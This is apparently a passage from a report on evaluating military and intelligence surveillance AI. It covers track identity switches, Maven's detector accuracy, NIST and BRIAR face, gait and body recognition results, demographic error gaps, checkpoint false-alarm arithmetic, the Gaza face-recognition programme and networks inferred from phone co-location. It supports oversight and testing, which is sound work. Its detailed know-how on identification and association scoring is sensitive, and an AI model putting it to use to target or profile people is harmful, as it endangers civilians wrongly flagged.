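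An identity switch occurs when a track moves from one object to another. Suppose two people walk towards each other, meet under an awning and then turn back. The filter projects both paths straight ahead, so when they reappear, the software may give each person the other's track. Tracks are therefore especially likely to swap when people meet, and later analysis may treat those meetings as evidence that the people are connected.

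When a tracker switches from one person or vehicle to another, it often leaves traces, such as a sudden change of speed, size or colour where the two tracks meet. To find these traces, an investigator needs to know which points on a track came from detections and which the filter only predicted. The investigator cannot tell them apart on a map that draws both as one continuous line.

### How far to trust a direction

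Consider a camera with pixels of 15 centimetres that takes two frames a second. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 0.7 metres between frames, or 4.7 pixels. Suppose each measured position is typically 2 pixels off to one side, and the errors at the start and end are independent. Together they amount to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 pixels. The resulting error in the heading depends on how far the person has walked:

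- Over one interval: arctan(2.83 / 4.67) ≈ 31°
- Over ten intervals: arctan(2.83 / 46.7) ≈ 3.5°

If an analyst extends the line 100 metres ahead, it will be about 61 metres off to one side when based on half a second of video, and about 6 metres off when based on five seconds. A statement that someone was "heading for" a particular building may therefore be worthless with the shorter clip but reasonable with the longer one.

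A higher frame rate alone doesn't solve the problem. At 12 frames a second the walker moves less than one pixel between frames, so a heading calculated from two neighbouring frames would be almost meaningless. The software has to measure movement over a longer time. A Kalman filter does this by combining many frames, though the first headings on a new track are still poor. The gain also depends on the person walking straight, because if they turn a corner during the five seconds, the average heading won't match the direction of either street.

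A car at 50 km/h moves 46 pixels in one interval, which cuts the heading error to about 3.5 degrees. But those 46 pixels are about 7 metres, more than the length of most cars, so the car's boxes in the two frames don't overlap and the tracker depends on its prediction to match them. Errors in camera compensation may also shift every object the same way for many frames, so they may not average out. Testers can measure these effects by filming volunteers who carry accurate positioning receivers and reporting the heading error for each length of track.

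### Scoring a track

IDF1 is a common measure of whether a tracker keeps identities apart. The tester pairs each true path with at most one track, choosing the pairs that agree in the most frames, and calculates:

IDF1 = 2 × correctly identified positions / (true positions + reported positions)

Suppose two cars are in view for 100 frames and the detector finds both every time, but their tracks swap after frame 60. Of the 200 true positions, 120 have the right identity, so IDF1 is 240/400, or 60%. An older measure, MOTA, starts from 100% and subtracts missed objects, false detections and identity switches as a share of the true positions. The only errors here are two identity switches, so MOTA is 99%. A supplier who quotes only MOTA can make a tracker look almost perfect even though 40% of its positions are assigned to the wrong car.

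The tracker in *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) was tested on three collections of drone video, and its IDF1 was 61.4% on VisDrone, 74.7% on UAVDT and 52.7% on VT-MOT-UAV. UAVDT contains only vehicles, which may partly explain its higher score. Missed and false detections also lower IDF1, so 61.4% does not mean that the tracker gets the identity wrong 39% of the time. Testers should separately measure how often identity switches occur and how long a track usually stays on the right object.

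The HOTA measure combines how well a tracker detects objects with how well it links those detections into tracks. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) used it to compare trackers with and without compensation for camera motion. Compensation helped on all three video collections tested, though only slightly on one that shows dancers. None of the three consists of drone footage, so how much compensation helps in aerial video needs to be tested separately.

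Scores on aerial video are also less certain than their decimal places imply, because one unusual video can noticeably change the result of a small test. *DMTrack* (2025) lists 56 training videos in VisDrone's tracking collection, but only seven for validation and two test sets of seven and six. Benchmark videos also tend to be short, whereas an analyst may want to follow a car for half an hour. If a track switched at random once every ten minutes on average, only about 5% of tracks would last half an hour without a switch.

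### Maven's detectors in the field

Published benchmarks don't include the military's own models, and few performance figures for them are public. More than half of Maven's detections in its early deployments were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Yet during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

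The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It isn't clear from the summary whether these are percentages of the objects present or of the objects reported, so a commander can't get the false-positive rate or precision they would need from these figures.

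Manson gave further figures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. Models that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets. Scores recovered after the suppliers retrained the models on new satellite images. These figures became public after Bloomberg's, but those for Ukraine relate to 2022. No newer overall percentage for Maven appears to be public.

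Manson also reported that the Maven team struggled to compare its models with people because it lacked a baseline for human performance. The team objected, reasonably, that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more ground. If analysts found 84% of the objects in the imagery they viewed but had time to view only a tenth of an area, they would find about 8% of the objects in it. A model that found 60% but searched the whole area would find far more. It would also produce false alarms across that area, and someone would have to check them.

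Official statements don't supply the missing information. NGA describes Maven's computer vision as distinguishing objects "with high accuracy", and Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models ran; delay had fallen by 80%. A more useful source is the standard model card, a document that typically describes a model's training, intended use and test results. MeriTalk reports that NGA has introduced one for accreditation, along with formal evaluation criteria. One of the two accredited models is Maven's own, and an overseer would naturally look in its card for results by terrain and weather.

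SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from an American policy organisation, is more optimistic, calling computer vision for monitoring objects mature and blaming slow adoption. The benchmark results partly support this where objects are large and conditions familiar, but the collapses in performance in Ukraine and the Philippines show that a model that is mature in one place can be unusable in another. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy in recognising ships was still below what anyone would want, even after a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. She also reports in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition on board drones had not been successful.

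The same interview describes suppliers retraining models overnight during the early weeks in Ukraine. That was probably better than keeping models that failed in snow, but test results from one version may not apply to the next. Testers need a fixed set of labelled images that the suppliers have never seen, so they can test each new version within hours.

### What a tester should vary

The Pentagon's office for operational testing has told testers to report results by condition and type of threat instead of averaging them. Troops need to know "under what conditions the system is effective and when it is not", according to its guidance, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. *LiG-DETR* includes a test of this kind, in which the detector was trained only on VisDrone images taken under cloud and then tried in other conditions.

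| Condition | Test images | AP, all objects | AP, small objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloudy | 1,016 | 34.8% | 23.6% |
| Sunny | 2,201 | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| Dusk | 711 | 30.2% | 18.9% |
| Fog | 734 | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| Night | 1,892 | 22.0% | 9.7% |
| Rain | 45 | 32.4% | 14.6% |

The detector's performance on small objects fell by more than half at night, and it also did worse in sunshine than at dusk. Weather may not be the only cause, because the groups of images may also differ in location and crowding, and 45 rainy images are too few to support firm conclusions about rain. A tester who can arrange the filming should keep the place and the vehicles the same and change one condition at a time. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory do something similar with hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of colour. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that they methodically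 vary the targets and sensors to learn how material, weather and sensor affect what the cameras record.

Tests should include every landscape where commanders may use the system, with vehicles both in the open and beside buildings. Testers should investigate separately whether the model recognises the vehicle or merely the desert around it. To test the effect of height, they can fly at increasing altitudes until detection fails. They should report the objects' size in pixels along with the altitude, because the lens and viewing angle also affect that size.

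Results from one sensor don't carry over to another. Thermal cameras can find people in darkness, and combining views from several positions can help with obstructions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which combining views found 93% of partly hidden people, with 96% precision. Manson told The Wire China that even a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

Testers should score crowded scenes separately, because an average can hide failures there. These scenes should include people walking close together, and civilians among vehicles of military interest. For decoys, testers can use inflatable tanks, wrecks and civilian objects of similar shape, such as water tankers, and view them with every sensor the system uses. They also need many scenes with no target, to measure how often the system reports one that isn't there.

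Testing three settings each for terrain, weather, height, sensor, crowding and decoys would produce 729 combinations, too many for most trials. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations that commanders expect to meet and those most likely to cause failure, and record which ones they left out. Each chosen combination needs enough trials to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. If a system finds 60 of 100 vehicles in independent trials, the true rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower. If it finds 6 of 10, the margin is about 30 points. Repeated frames of the same parked truck are not independent trials, because whatever hides the truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

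## Testing whether a person is correctly identified

A track shows where somebody went but not who they were. To name the person, software has to compare the video with stored pictures of known people. Testers need to measure how often it picks the wrong name and how often it misses someone whose picture is stored. Both error rates depend heavily on the images. With good portraits, the best systems miss about one such person in a thousand, but in a demanding test of long-range video, a leading research system missed nearly half.

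### How a face, a walk or a body becomes an embedding

One common way to train a network to produce embeddings uses three pictures at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Suppose the network gives the matching pair a similarity of 0.6 and a mismatched pair 0.5, and the training program requires a gap of at least 0.3. The gap is 0.1, which is 0.2 too small, so the program adjusts the weights to raise the matching pair's similarity and lower the mismatched pair's.

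*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system from four American universities that recognises people by combining face, gait (the way a person walks) and body shape. FarSight must match a blurred figure outdoors with a clear picture on file, so its training compares a close-range picture of a person with pictures taken from far away.

Face models usually work best when the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions in the image. Software often fails to align them in long-range video, so FarSight's face model also takes their positions as input and allows for a face that is tilted or badly cropped.

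Older gait models reduced each frame to an outline or a stick figure. FarSight's gait model, BigGait, starts from a general-purpose vision network. It resizes each cropped body to 448 by 224 pixels and divides it into 512 patches. The vision network converts each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers remove the background, keep the shape of the body and smooth away textures such as the pattern on a shirt. The model then combines the frames into one embedding for the walk. Enlarging a small figure adds no detail, and a change of clothing or walking speed can still alter the result.

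The body-shape model is meant to respond to a person's build and ignore their clothes. It learns from 16 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "muscular" and "slender", and from artificial three-dimensional bodies. But many people have a similar build, and body shape was the weakest of FarSight's three cues in searches where the person might not be on file.

### Recognising someone again without a name

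Re-identification means recognising a person in one camera's footage whom another camera has already filmed. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a separate task from identification. Suppose a camera at a market films a woman at 10:00 and another films her at a bus station at 10:20. Re-identification software can match the two clips to the same person without using a list of names. Her coat is a useful clue over twenty minutes, but it becomes misleading if she takes it off or someone else is wearing the same model.

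A system can name a person only if it has a stored picture that somebody has labelled with a name. That picture may be ten years old, and the label may be wrong.

Errors in re-identification and face recognition can compound each other. If re-identification has linked six sightings and face recognition then matches a name to the last one, all six are given that name. If the name is wrong, all six sightings go into a stranger's record. A wrong link mixes the movements of two people, as does an identity switch in tracking within a single camera's footage. An investigator therefore needs to know which sightings include a face match and which the software linked only by appearance. Testers should also measure the two tasks separately.

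### Two error rates for an incomplete list

Most people who pass a surveillance camera are not on the operator's list, so the system must be able to report that it recognises nobody. This is open-set identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, measures it with two error rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines them as follows:

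- The false-negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for listed people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.
- The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that return anyone at or above the threshold.

To use invented figures, suppose testers search for 100 listed and 1,000 unlisted people at three thresholds.

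| Threshold | Listed people missed | Unlisted people flagged | Miss rate | False-positive identification rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 0.1% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as missing only 10% of listed people, or as wrongly flagging only one unlisted person in a thousand, but the system cannot achieve both rates at the same threshold. A buyer should ask for both rates measured at a single threshold.

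Neither rate shows how often the system confuses one listed person with another, which is a dangerous mistake. If the system returns a senior commander's name for a low-ranking member who is also on the list, the search counts as a miss, just as if the system had returned nothing. Testers should count these cases separately when the two people would be treated differently.

The scores are not probabilities either. FarSight's threshold for accepting a match in an open-set search is 1.16, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Other developers use scales that run to 100 or 10,000, and NIST warns that thresholds often change meaning between versions of the same algorithm. The old threshold may therefore produce different error rates after a software update, so testers have to measure them again.

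Some systems have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, such as the twenty closest faces. Police investigators have traditionally worked this way. Every search for an unlisted person then produces twenty wrong names, and a human has to rule out each one.

The length of the list matters as well. If a system compares each face with every entry, *m* is the chance that two different people match in one comparison and *N* is the number of entries, then:

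false-positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

For small rates, the chance of wrongly flagging an unlisted passer-by is roughly *N* × *m*, where *N* is the number of people on the list and *m* is the false match rate for a single comparison. With *m* at one in a million, a list of 1,000 people wrongly flags about 0.1% of unlisted passers-by, and a list of 100,000 flags about 9.5%. An intelligence unit that adds names just in case therefore makes false alarms more likely for everybody. These figures assume independent comparisons, and some algorithms keep the overall false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows, so testers should use a list as long as the one operators intend to use.

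### NIST's results with portraits

Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which tests them on pictures the developers have never seen. In one of its main tests, the algorithm searches a gallery of 12 million police photographs. The most accurate algorithm missed 0.12% of listed people at a false-positive identification rate of 0.3%, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's undated summary of the results. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in this category, a miss rate of 0.12%. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* put the miss rate of NEC, a Japanese competitor, at 0.15%.

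The ranking has since changed. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come first in most scenarios in NIST's latest update, including all those that use police photographs. A buyer cannot learn from a ranking how many people an algorithm misses, and the differences among the leading algorithms are tiny compared with the effect of a bad picture.

Most of the pictures in these tests are of good quality. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main collection as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled live photos" of 12.3 million people. People posing for police or visa photographs stand close to the camera and face it, unlike people crossing a street. Even with these photos, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish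 true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved since 2019, but blur, poor exposure and ageing still cause misses, according to NIST's current guidance.

### Faces in video

NIST has also tested face recognition in video twice. The first round, reported in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, used recordings of people who were mostly unaware of the cameras. In 2024, NIST repeated the test on the same six collections of recordings with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the best result from each round.

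| Setting | People in gallery | Minutes of video | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 7,995 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 2,883 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 600 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television footage | 935 | 699 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

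The improvement is large, and it undermines the old assumption that face recognition works only when people cooperate. But interpreting the miss rates also requires the false-positive counts beside them. If the ten false positives on the concourse are the total for all the footage there, the rate is about one per five hours of video. At that rate, ten cameras running at once would produce about one every half hour.

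The 2024 round added long-range video, with support from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), the new video included footage taken from 300 metres or more, from elevated cameras and through atmospheric turbulence, the shimmer that warm air produces. Hom and colleagues report that in one part of the test, where people cooperated and the camera had a long lens, recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. People who keep moving or look away are presumably harder to recognise at the same distances.

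NIST's counting rules favour the software in one respect. If an algorithm splits one person's appearance into three tracks and recognises the person in only one, NIST counts a success. That is sensible for a test of recognition, but an operator would see one named person and two unknown ones. NIST also counts several false matches for an unlisted person in one video as a single false match, although each may reach a reviewer as a separate alarm.

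### BRIAR and FarSight

IARPA started the Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range programme (BRIAR) in 2021 to develop ways to recognise people from far away and from above. Its teams photographed and filmed participants indoors from many angles, then filmed them outdoors from up to 1,000 metres away and from aircraft flying as high as 400 metres, with cameras pointed down by up to 50 degrees. The training data cover 3,194 people, who changed clothes between recordings.

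FarSight, one of the systems developed in this programme, has four modules.

1. **Detection and tracking.** One detector finds bodies and faces and pairs them up. Because it sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, a second detector has to confirm each body. The tracker stores samples of each person's appearance, so that it can restore the right identity after people cross in front of one another.
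2. **Restoration.** A network reduces the effects of turbulence on the face. Ordinary image enhancement can invent facial details and so make one person resemble another. To limit this, the researchers trained restoration and recognition together and tested a classifier that skips restoration when it is unlikely to help.
3. **Encoding.** The face, gait and body-shape models each produce an embedding, which the system compares with the embeddings on file.
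4. **Fusion.** A quality estimator judges how usable the face is, and the system weights its calculations accordingly. Suppose a calculation that relies mainly on the face gives a match score of 0.9, and one that relies on gait and body gives 0.5. With a weight of 0.8 on the face, the combined score is 0.82. With a blurred face and a weight of 0.1, it is 0.54.

Some modules helped more than others. In separate experiments on an earlier version of the BRIAR test, restoration lowered the face model's miss rate from 52.4% to 49.9%, while quality-based fusion lowered the whole system's miss rate from 49.1% to 42.9%. The researchers also trained the gait model with people they had left out of the gallery, so that it learned to give strangers low scores, but this lowered its miss rate only from 79.7% to 77.4%.

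The main test used difficult clips of 424 people, filmed from far away or from above. At the threshold used, the system wrongly flagged 1% of unlisted people. The table gives the share of listed people's clips in which the system failed to find the right person.

| System | Face visible | Face hidden or unusable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Face only | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait only | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape only | 83.1% | 86.6% |
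| All three combined | 44.9% | 69.3% |
| Earlier FarSight, all three combined | 79.2% | 91.1% |

Combining the cues helps, and the new version is much better than the old one, but it still fails in nearly half of searches where the face is visible and more than two-thirds where it is not. A face counts as visible if the head is at least 20 pixels high. For a head about 24 centimetres high, each pixel can cover no more than about 1.2 centimetres. Each pixel of the wide-area camera described earlier covers 15 centimetres, some twelve times as much.

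The paper's abstract reports gains of 34.1% in one-to-one verification and 17.8% in closed-set identification, and a 34.3% reduction in open-set errors. These are percentage-point changes. The verification gain is for clips without a usable face, while the other two figures are for clips with one. In open-set searches without a usable face, the miss rate fell by 21.8 points.

Closed-set identification results are especially suspect because everyone in the test is on the list, and the system succeeds if the right person is among its twenty best guesses. On clips with visible faces, the gait model alone succeeded 93.2% of the time, but it missed the right person in 75.9% of searches when it had to reject strangers and score the right person above a threshold. A briefing that called gait recognition "93% accurate" would be quoting a real result, but one with little bearing on its use at a checkpoint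 or on a drone.

The galleries also held an unusually large amount of material on each person. One of the two had 79,480 photographs and 10,499 video tracks of 883 people, an average of about 90 photographs and 12 tracks each. An army is unlikely to have that much material on someone it is looking for, and a gait model cannot identify a person without a stored video of them walking.

FarSight did better in a comparison that Liu and colleagues attribute to NIST's 2025 video evaluation. It missed 32% of searches at the same 1% false-positive rate, against 54% for another BRIAR team and 53% and 66% for two commercial systems. The gallery was different and contained clearer, portrait-like pictures, so the better score does not show that FarSight improved. The published descriptions of the test also differ, so it is not entirely clear what the 32% measures. Liu and colleagues say the gallery held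 one frontal photograph per person, in which case FarSight probably relied mostly on the face. NIST's slides describe a gallery with a varying mixture of photographs and video. They also list body and gait recognition as out of scope and do not include FarSight's developers among the 11 participants, so NIST may have run the BRIAR systems separately. The result is good evidence that FarSight beats its rivals at long range, but it does little to predict how well FarSight would perform in the field.

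### Errors that fall unevenly

A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, but error rates can differ sharply between groups. NIST measures this with a gallery of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false-positive identification rate for East European women is 0.2%, then measures the same rate for the other groups.

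For one of NIST's example algorithms, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women. For another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would mean that about 40% of searches for unlisted East Asian women produced a false match. Part of that difference arises because the gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so there are more chances of finding a lookalike. If nearly all false matches are between members of the same group, the rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high for East Asian women.

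Age also affects the rate of false positives. In one-to-one comparisons, one algorithm wrongly matched two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 attempts, and two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000. Across algorithms, NIST generally finds more false positives for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old, though there are exceptions.

The differences in false positives appear even with good portraits, so better photographs will not necessarily remove them. NIST attributes them to training data that lack diversity and to developers who did not train their algorithms to equalise the rates. Misses depend more on the camera, and can increase when it underexposes dark skin or points up at a tall person's face.

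NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false-positive rate. This protects that group from false alarms but causes more misses overall. It works only if the tests included the people whom the system will search. A threshold that a supplier chose using European faces may produce far more false alarms elsewhere, and the operator would see no sign of this on screen.

### What an alarm at a checkpoint is worth

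Suppose a camera watches a checkpoint that 10,000 unlisted people and five listed people pass in a day. The false-positive identification rate is 1% and the miss rate is 30%, slightly better than FarSight's best result:

- False alarms: 10,000 × 1% = 100
- Correct alarms: 5 × 70% = 3.5
- Precision: 3.5 / 103.5 ≈ 3.4%

About one alarm in 30 is correct, so a soldier who believes that the system is "99% accurate" and detains everyone it flags will detain about 29 wrong people for each right one. The share of correct alarms falls to about one in 37 with FarSight's 44.9% miss rate, and to about one in 66 with the 69.3% miss rate for hidden faces.

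The low base rate at the checkpoint explains most of this. In a compound where five of the 50 people are on the list, about 89% of the same system's alarms would be right. An alarm looks the same in both places, so a commander needs an estimate of how many of the people present are likely to be on the list.

For half the alarms at the checkpoint to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.035% without any increase in the miss rate. Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this. The BRIAR test is also too small to establish such a low rate, because one false alarm among its 1,619 difficult tracks would give a rate of 0.06%. A supplier who promises fewer than one false alarm in a thousand needs to show results from a test on many thousands of unlisted people.

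The daily total also doesn't show whether the same people are misidentified repeatedly. Someone who resembles a listed person may trigger a false alarm nearly every time they pass. If false alarms were random, a person who passed every day for a month would have about a 26% chance of triggering at least one. Soldiers could easily read repeated alarms as growing evidence, although the system is repeating the same mistake.

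Large numbers of false alarms have been a practical problem in civilian use. NIST's slides cite the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that a system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid generated "thousands of false-positive matches". The commission banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance.

### Face recognition in Gaza

Israel has used this kind of search in war. In March 2024 Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times reported, in *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, that Israeli military intelligence had started a face recognition programme in Gaza in late 2023. Her sources, mainly anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the programme first looked for Israeli hostages and later for people with links to Hamas, partly through cameras at checkpoints on the road Palestinians were using to flee south. It used software from the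 Israeli company Corsight together with Google Photos, to which officers uploaded pictures of known people. The programme is separate from Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as possible militants.

One officer said the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces. The NIST and BRIAR results would lead one to expect this. There appears to be no public count of false matches, correct matches or people scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate the programme's error rates or precision.

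In the best-known case, soldiers picked the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of the crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023. He said they beat and interrogated him before releasing him about two days later, and he denied any link to Hamas. Intelligence officials told the newspaper that cameras had recognised his face and that a program had found him on a list of wanted people.

The soldiers called him by his own name, so the face match may well have been correct and the list wrong, although press accounts often describe this as a misidentification. Neither of NIST's error rates would include such a mistake, because finding a listed person counts as a success even if that person should never have been on the list. Reviewers of such a programme therefore have to audit the list as well as the software, and establish who added each name, on what evidence, and how a person can be removed.

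The Israeli military declined to discuss its intelligence capabilities, but said it carries out necessary security operations while making significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people. Google said its product groups similar faces and does not supply the identities of unknown people. This is consistent with the officers' account that the names came from the pictures they uploaded.

Some of the missing evidence should exist, because Corsight was among the 11 developers in NIST's 2024 video test and NIST sent the participants report cards with their results. A legislator or a court could ask to see them. The report cards would not establish how the software performs on the people of Gaza, since none of the four regions in NIST's one-to-many demographic test includes an Arab country. To find that out, the military would need to run its own test with local faces, the actual checkpoint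 cameras and the threshold its soldiers use.

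## Checking a social network inferred from movements and messages

After software identifies a person, it may look for the people they meet, call or travel with. It usually stores the result as a network in which each person is a node and each inferred tie is a line between two nodes. A tie normally has a weight, a number that represents how much evidence supports it. Testers need to find out how many of the ties are real. Analysts also need to work out what a real tie means, because a fighter has ties to his mother, his grocer and his doctor. Systems that score people as suspects, such as Israel's Lavender and the one described in the NSA's *SKYNET* slides, use these ties as inputs.

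### From records to ties

Developers commonly build ties from four kinds of record:

- **Calls and messages:** how often two numbers were in contact, or for how long.
- **Shared places:** how often two people or phones were at the same place at about the same time.
- **Joint travel:** how many places in a row two phones reached together.
- **Shared groups:** how many chat groups or organisations two people both belong to.

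Suppose two phones exchanged three calls, were together at eight places and belong to one chat group. If each item counts as one point, the tie between their owners has a weight of 12. If the developer makes each call worth five points, the weight is 24. With a threshold of 20, only the second rule links the owners, so an overseer should ask for the scoring rule as well as the threshold.

Large groups need particular care because a chat group with 200 members contains 19,900 pairs of people, most of whom may never have communicated with each other. Some developers therefore give each pair less weight in larger groups.

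The definition of a meeting also varies. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) uses phone locations from the US data company Cuebiq. It counts a meeting when two people stopped within 30 metres of the same place, such as a café, and their stays overlapped by at least five minutes. It excludes places in the neighbourhoods where each person lived or worked, since people coincide there without choosing to. *The hierarchical organization of urban social overlap* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting two people as co-present if their records at a location fall within 30 minutes of each other, so one may have left before the other arrived.

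Researchers in this field tend to be careful about what such links mean. The Cuebiq study describes its results as opportunities to interact, not observed friendships. In *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility*, researchers linked users of the app Foursquare who visited nearby places within the same hour, but said they did not know whether the users had any relationship. An analyst who labels the same kind of link "associate" makes a stronger claim than either team did.

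### The founding studies

*Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (Eagle, Pentland and Lazer, 2009) reports a nine-month study of 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their phones logged calls and detected other participants' phones nearby, and the participants reported in surveys who their friends were. The two sources only partly agreed, in part because people misremembered how much time they spent near one another. The researchers could infer 95% of the friendships from the phone data alone, because friends had distinctive patterns in their calls and in when and where they were together.

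That result showed that phone data contain a lot of information about friendship. But 95% is the share of friendships the method found, and that figure alone is not enough to tell how many other pairs it would wrongly link. The study was also small, with 94 participants and therefore 4,371 possible pairs. A town of 10,000 people has about 50 million.

Crandall, Backstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring social ties from geographic coincidences*, used a much larger dataset of 38 million photographs posted on Flickr by about half a million people. They divided the world into a grid and counted the squares in which two people had both taken a photograph within a set number of days of each other. They checked whether the two were contacts on Flickr. As few as three such coincidences at different times and places could predict a tie with high probability.

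Because coincidences must be in different places to count separately, two people who coincide 30 times at one market have a count of one. People also take and post photographs much less often than their phones register with a mast, so a coincidence between photographs is rarer and probably means more. An intelligence unit that counts every shared mast therefore cannot assume that three coincidences are enough.

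### How many ties chance produces

Suppose 10,000 people each visit a market once a day and choose one of ten hourly slots at random. None of them knows any of the others. On a given day, two people choose the same slot with a probability of one in ten. The probability that they coincide on at least ten of 30 days is the sum of the probabilities of exactly 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 30 matches:

P(10 or more) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(30 − *k*), for *k* = 10 to 30, ≈ 0.045%

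Here C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 30. Because 10,000 people form 49,995,000 pairs, even this small probability means that about 22,700 pairs with no tie would coincide ten times or more. Each person would have between four and five false associates on average. If the market also had 5,000 pairs of real associates who met that often, only about 18% of the links would be real.

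If people chose their hours evenly, as the example assumes, raising the threshold to 15 coincidences would leave about two false pairs. But if a quarter of all visits fell in each of two busy hours, and the rest were spread evenly over the other eight, about 640,000 pairs would coincide at least ten times and about 590 at least 15 times. A supplier who assumes that visits are spread evenly may therefore underestimate the number of false pairs by a factor of nearly 30 at a threshold of ten, and by far more at 15.

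Real movement data have many more repeated coincidences than the random market. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* reports that in New York and Tokyo the number of pairs with *n* coincidences was roughly proportional to 1/*n*³, so pairs with 20 coincidences are one-eighth as common as pairs with ten. In the random market, a pair would almost never reach 20. Some pairs in New York and Tokyo are surely friends while others merely share a routine, and the counts alone cannot show which are which.

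*Inferring signed social networks from contact patterns* (Ferenczi, Young and Peel, 2026) presents a method that tries to distinguish people who avoid each other from people who have little opportunity to meet. The method sorts people into groups whose members can mix freely, such as a school class. Within a group, the expected rate of meetings is lowest for two people who dislike each other, higher for two with no relationship and highest for friends. A single rate covers all chance encounters between people in different groups. The method tries many combinations of groups, relationships and rates, and calculates how probable each relationship is given the number of meetings.

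The same number of meetings can be ordinary or remarkable, depending on how much opportunity two people had to meet. Suppose, using invented rates, that in each observation period classmates with no relationship have a 10% chance of meeting, friends 30%, and pupils from different classes 1%. Two pupils meet in 12 periods out of 100. If they are classmates, that count is about 7,600 times as probable for an unconnected pair as for friends. If they are in different classes, chance would produce only about one meeting, so 12 would need another explanation.

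Ferenczi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true relationships, and on contacts in a French high school, where its results were consistent with friendship surveys. Armed forces rarely have a similar survey to check their results against. The method also assumes that groups stay stable while the data are collected, which is doubtful when people are fleeing from place to place.

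### Predicting ties that nobody has observed

Link prediction means estimating which missing lines in a network ought to be there. A common tool is a graph neural network, which gives each node an embedding and repeatedly updates it from the embeddings of the node's neighbours. Suppose each embedding is a single number, one person has 0.2, and that person's two neighbours have 0.9 and 0.7. A simple rule might take half of the person's own number and half of the neighbours' average:

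0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

After a second round, the number also contains information from the neighbours' neighbours. Real neural networks use long embeddings and learn the update rule from examples. To predict a tie, the software compares two people's embeddings, often by multiplying matching positions, as in face matching, and turns the result into a score.

This process can spread a mistake. If a program wrongly links a man to a militant, the militant's embedding changes the man's embedding in the first round and his relatives' embeddings in the second. A relative may then receive a high score because of a tie to someone they have never met.

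To train the model, developers usually hide some known links and adjust it until it scores them higher than pairs with no recorded link. *Graph Network Modeling Techniques for Visualizing Human Mobility Patterns* (2025) describes randomly splitting the known links in movement data into a training set and a test set. Such a test measures how well the model recovers the kind of links already in the data. If those links came from shared phone masts, a high score means only that the model can predict who shared a mast. To test whether it finds real relationships, evaluators need a sample of relationships established by other means.

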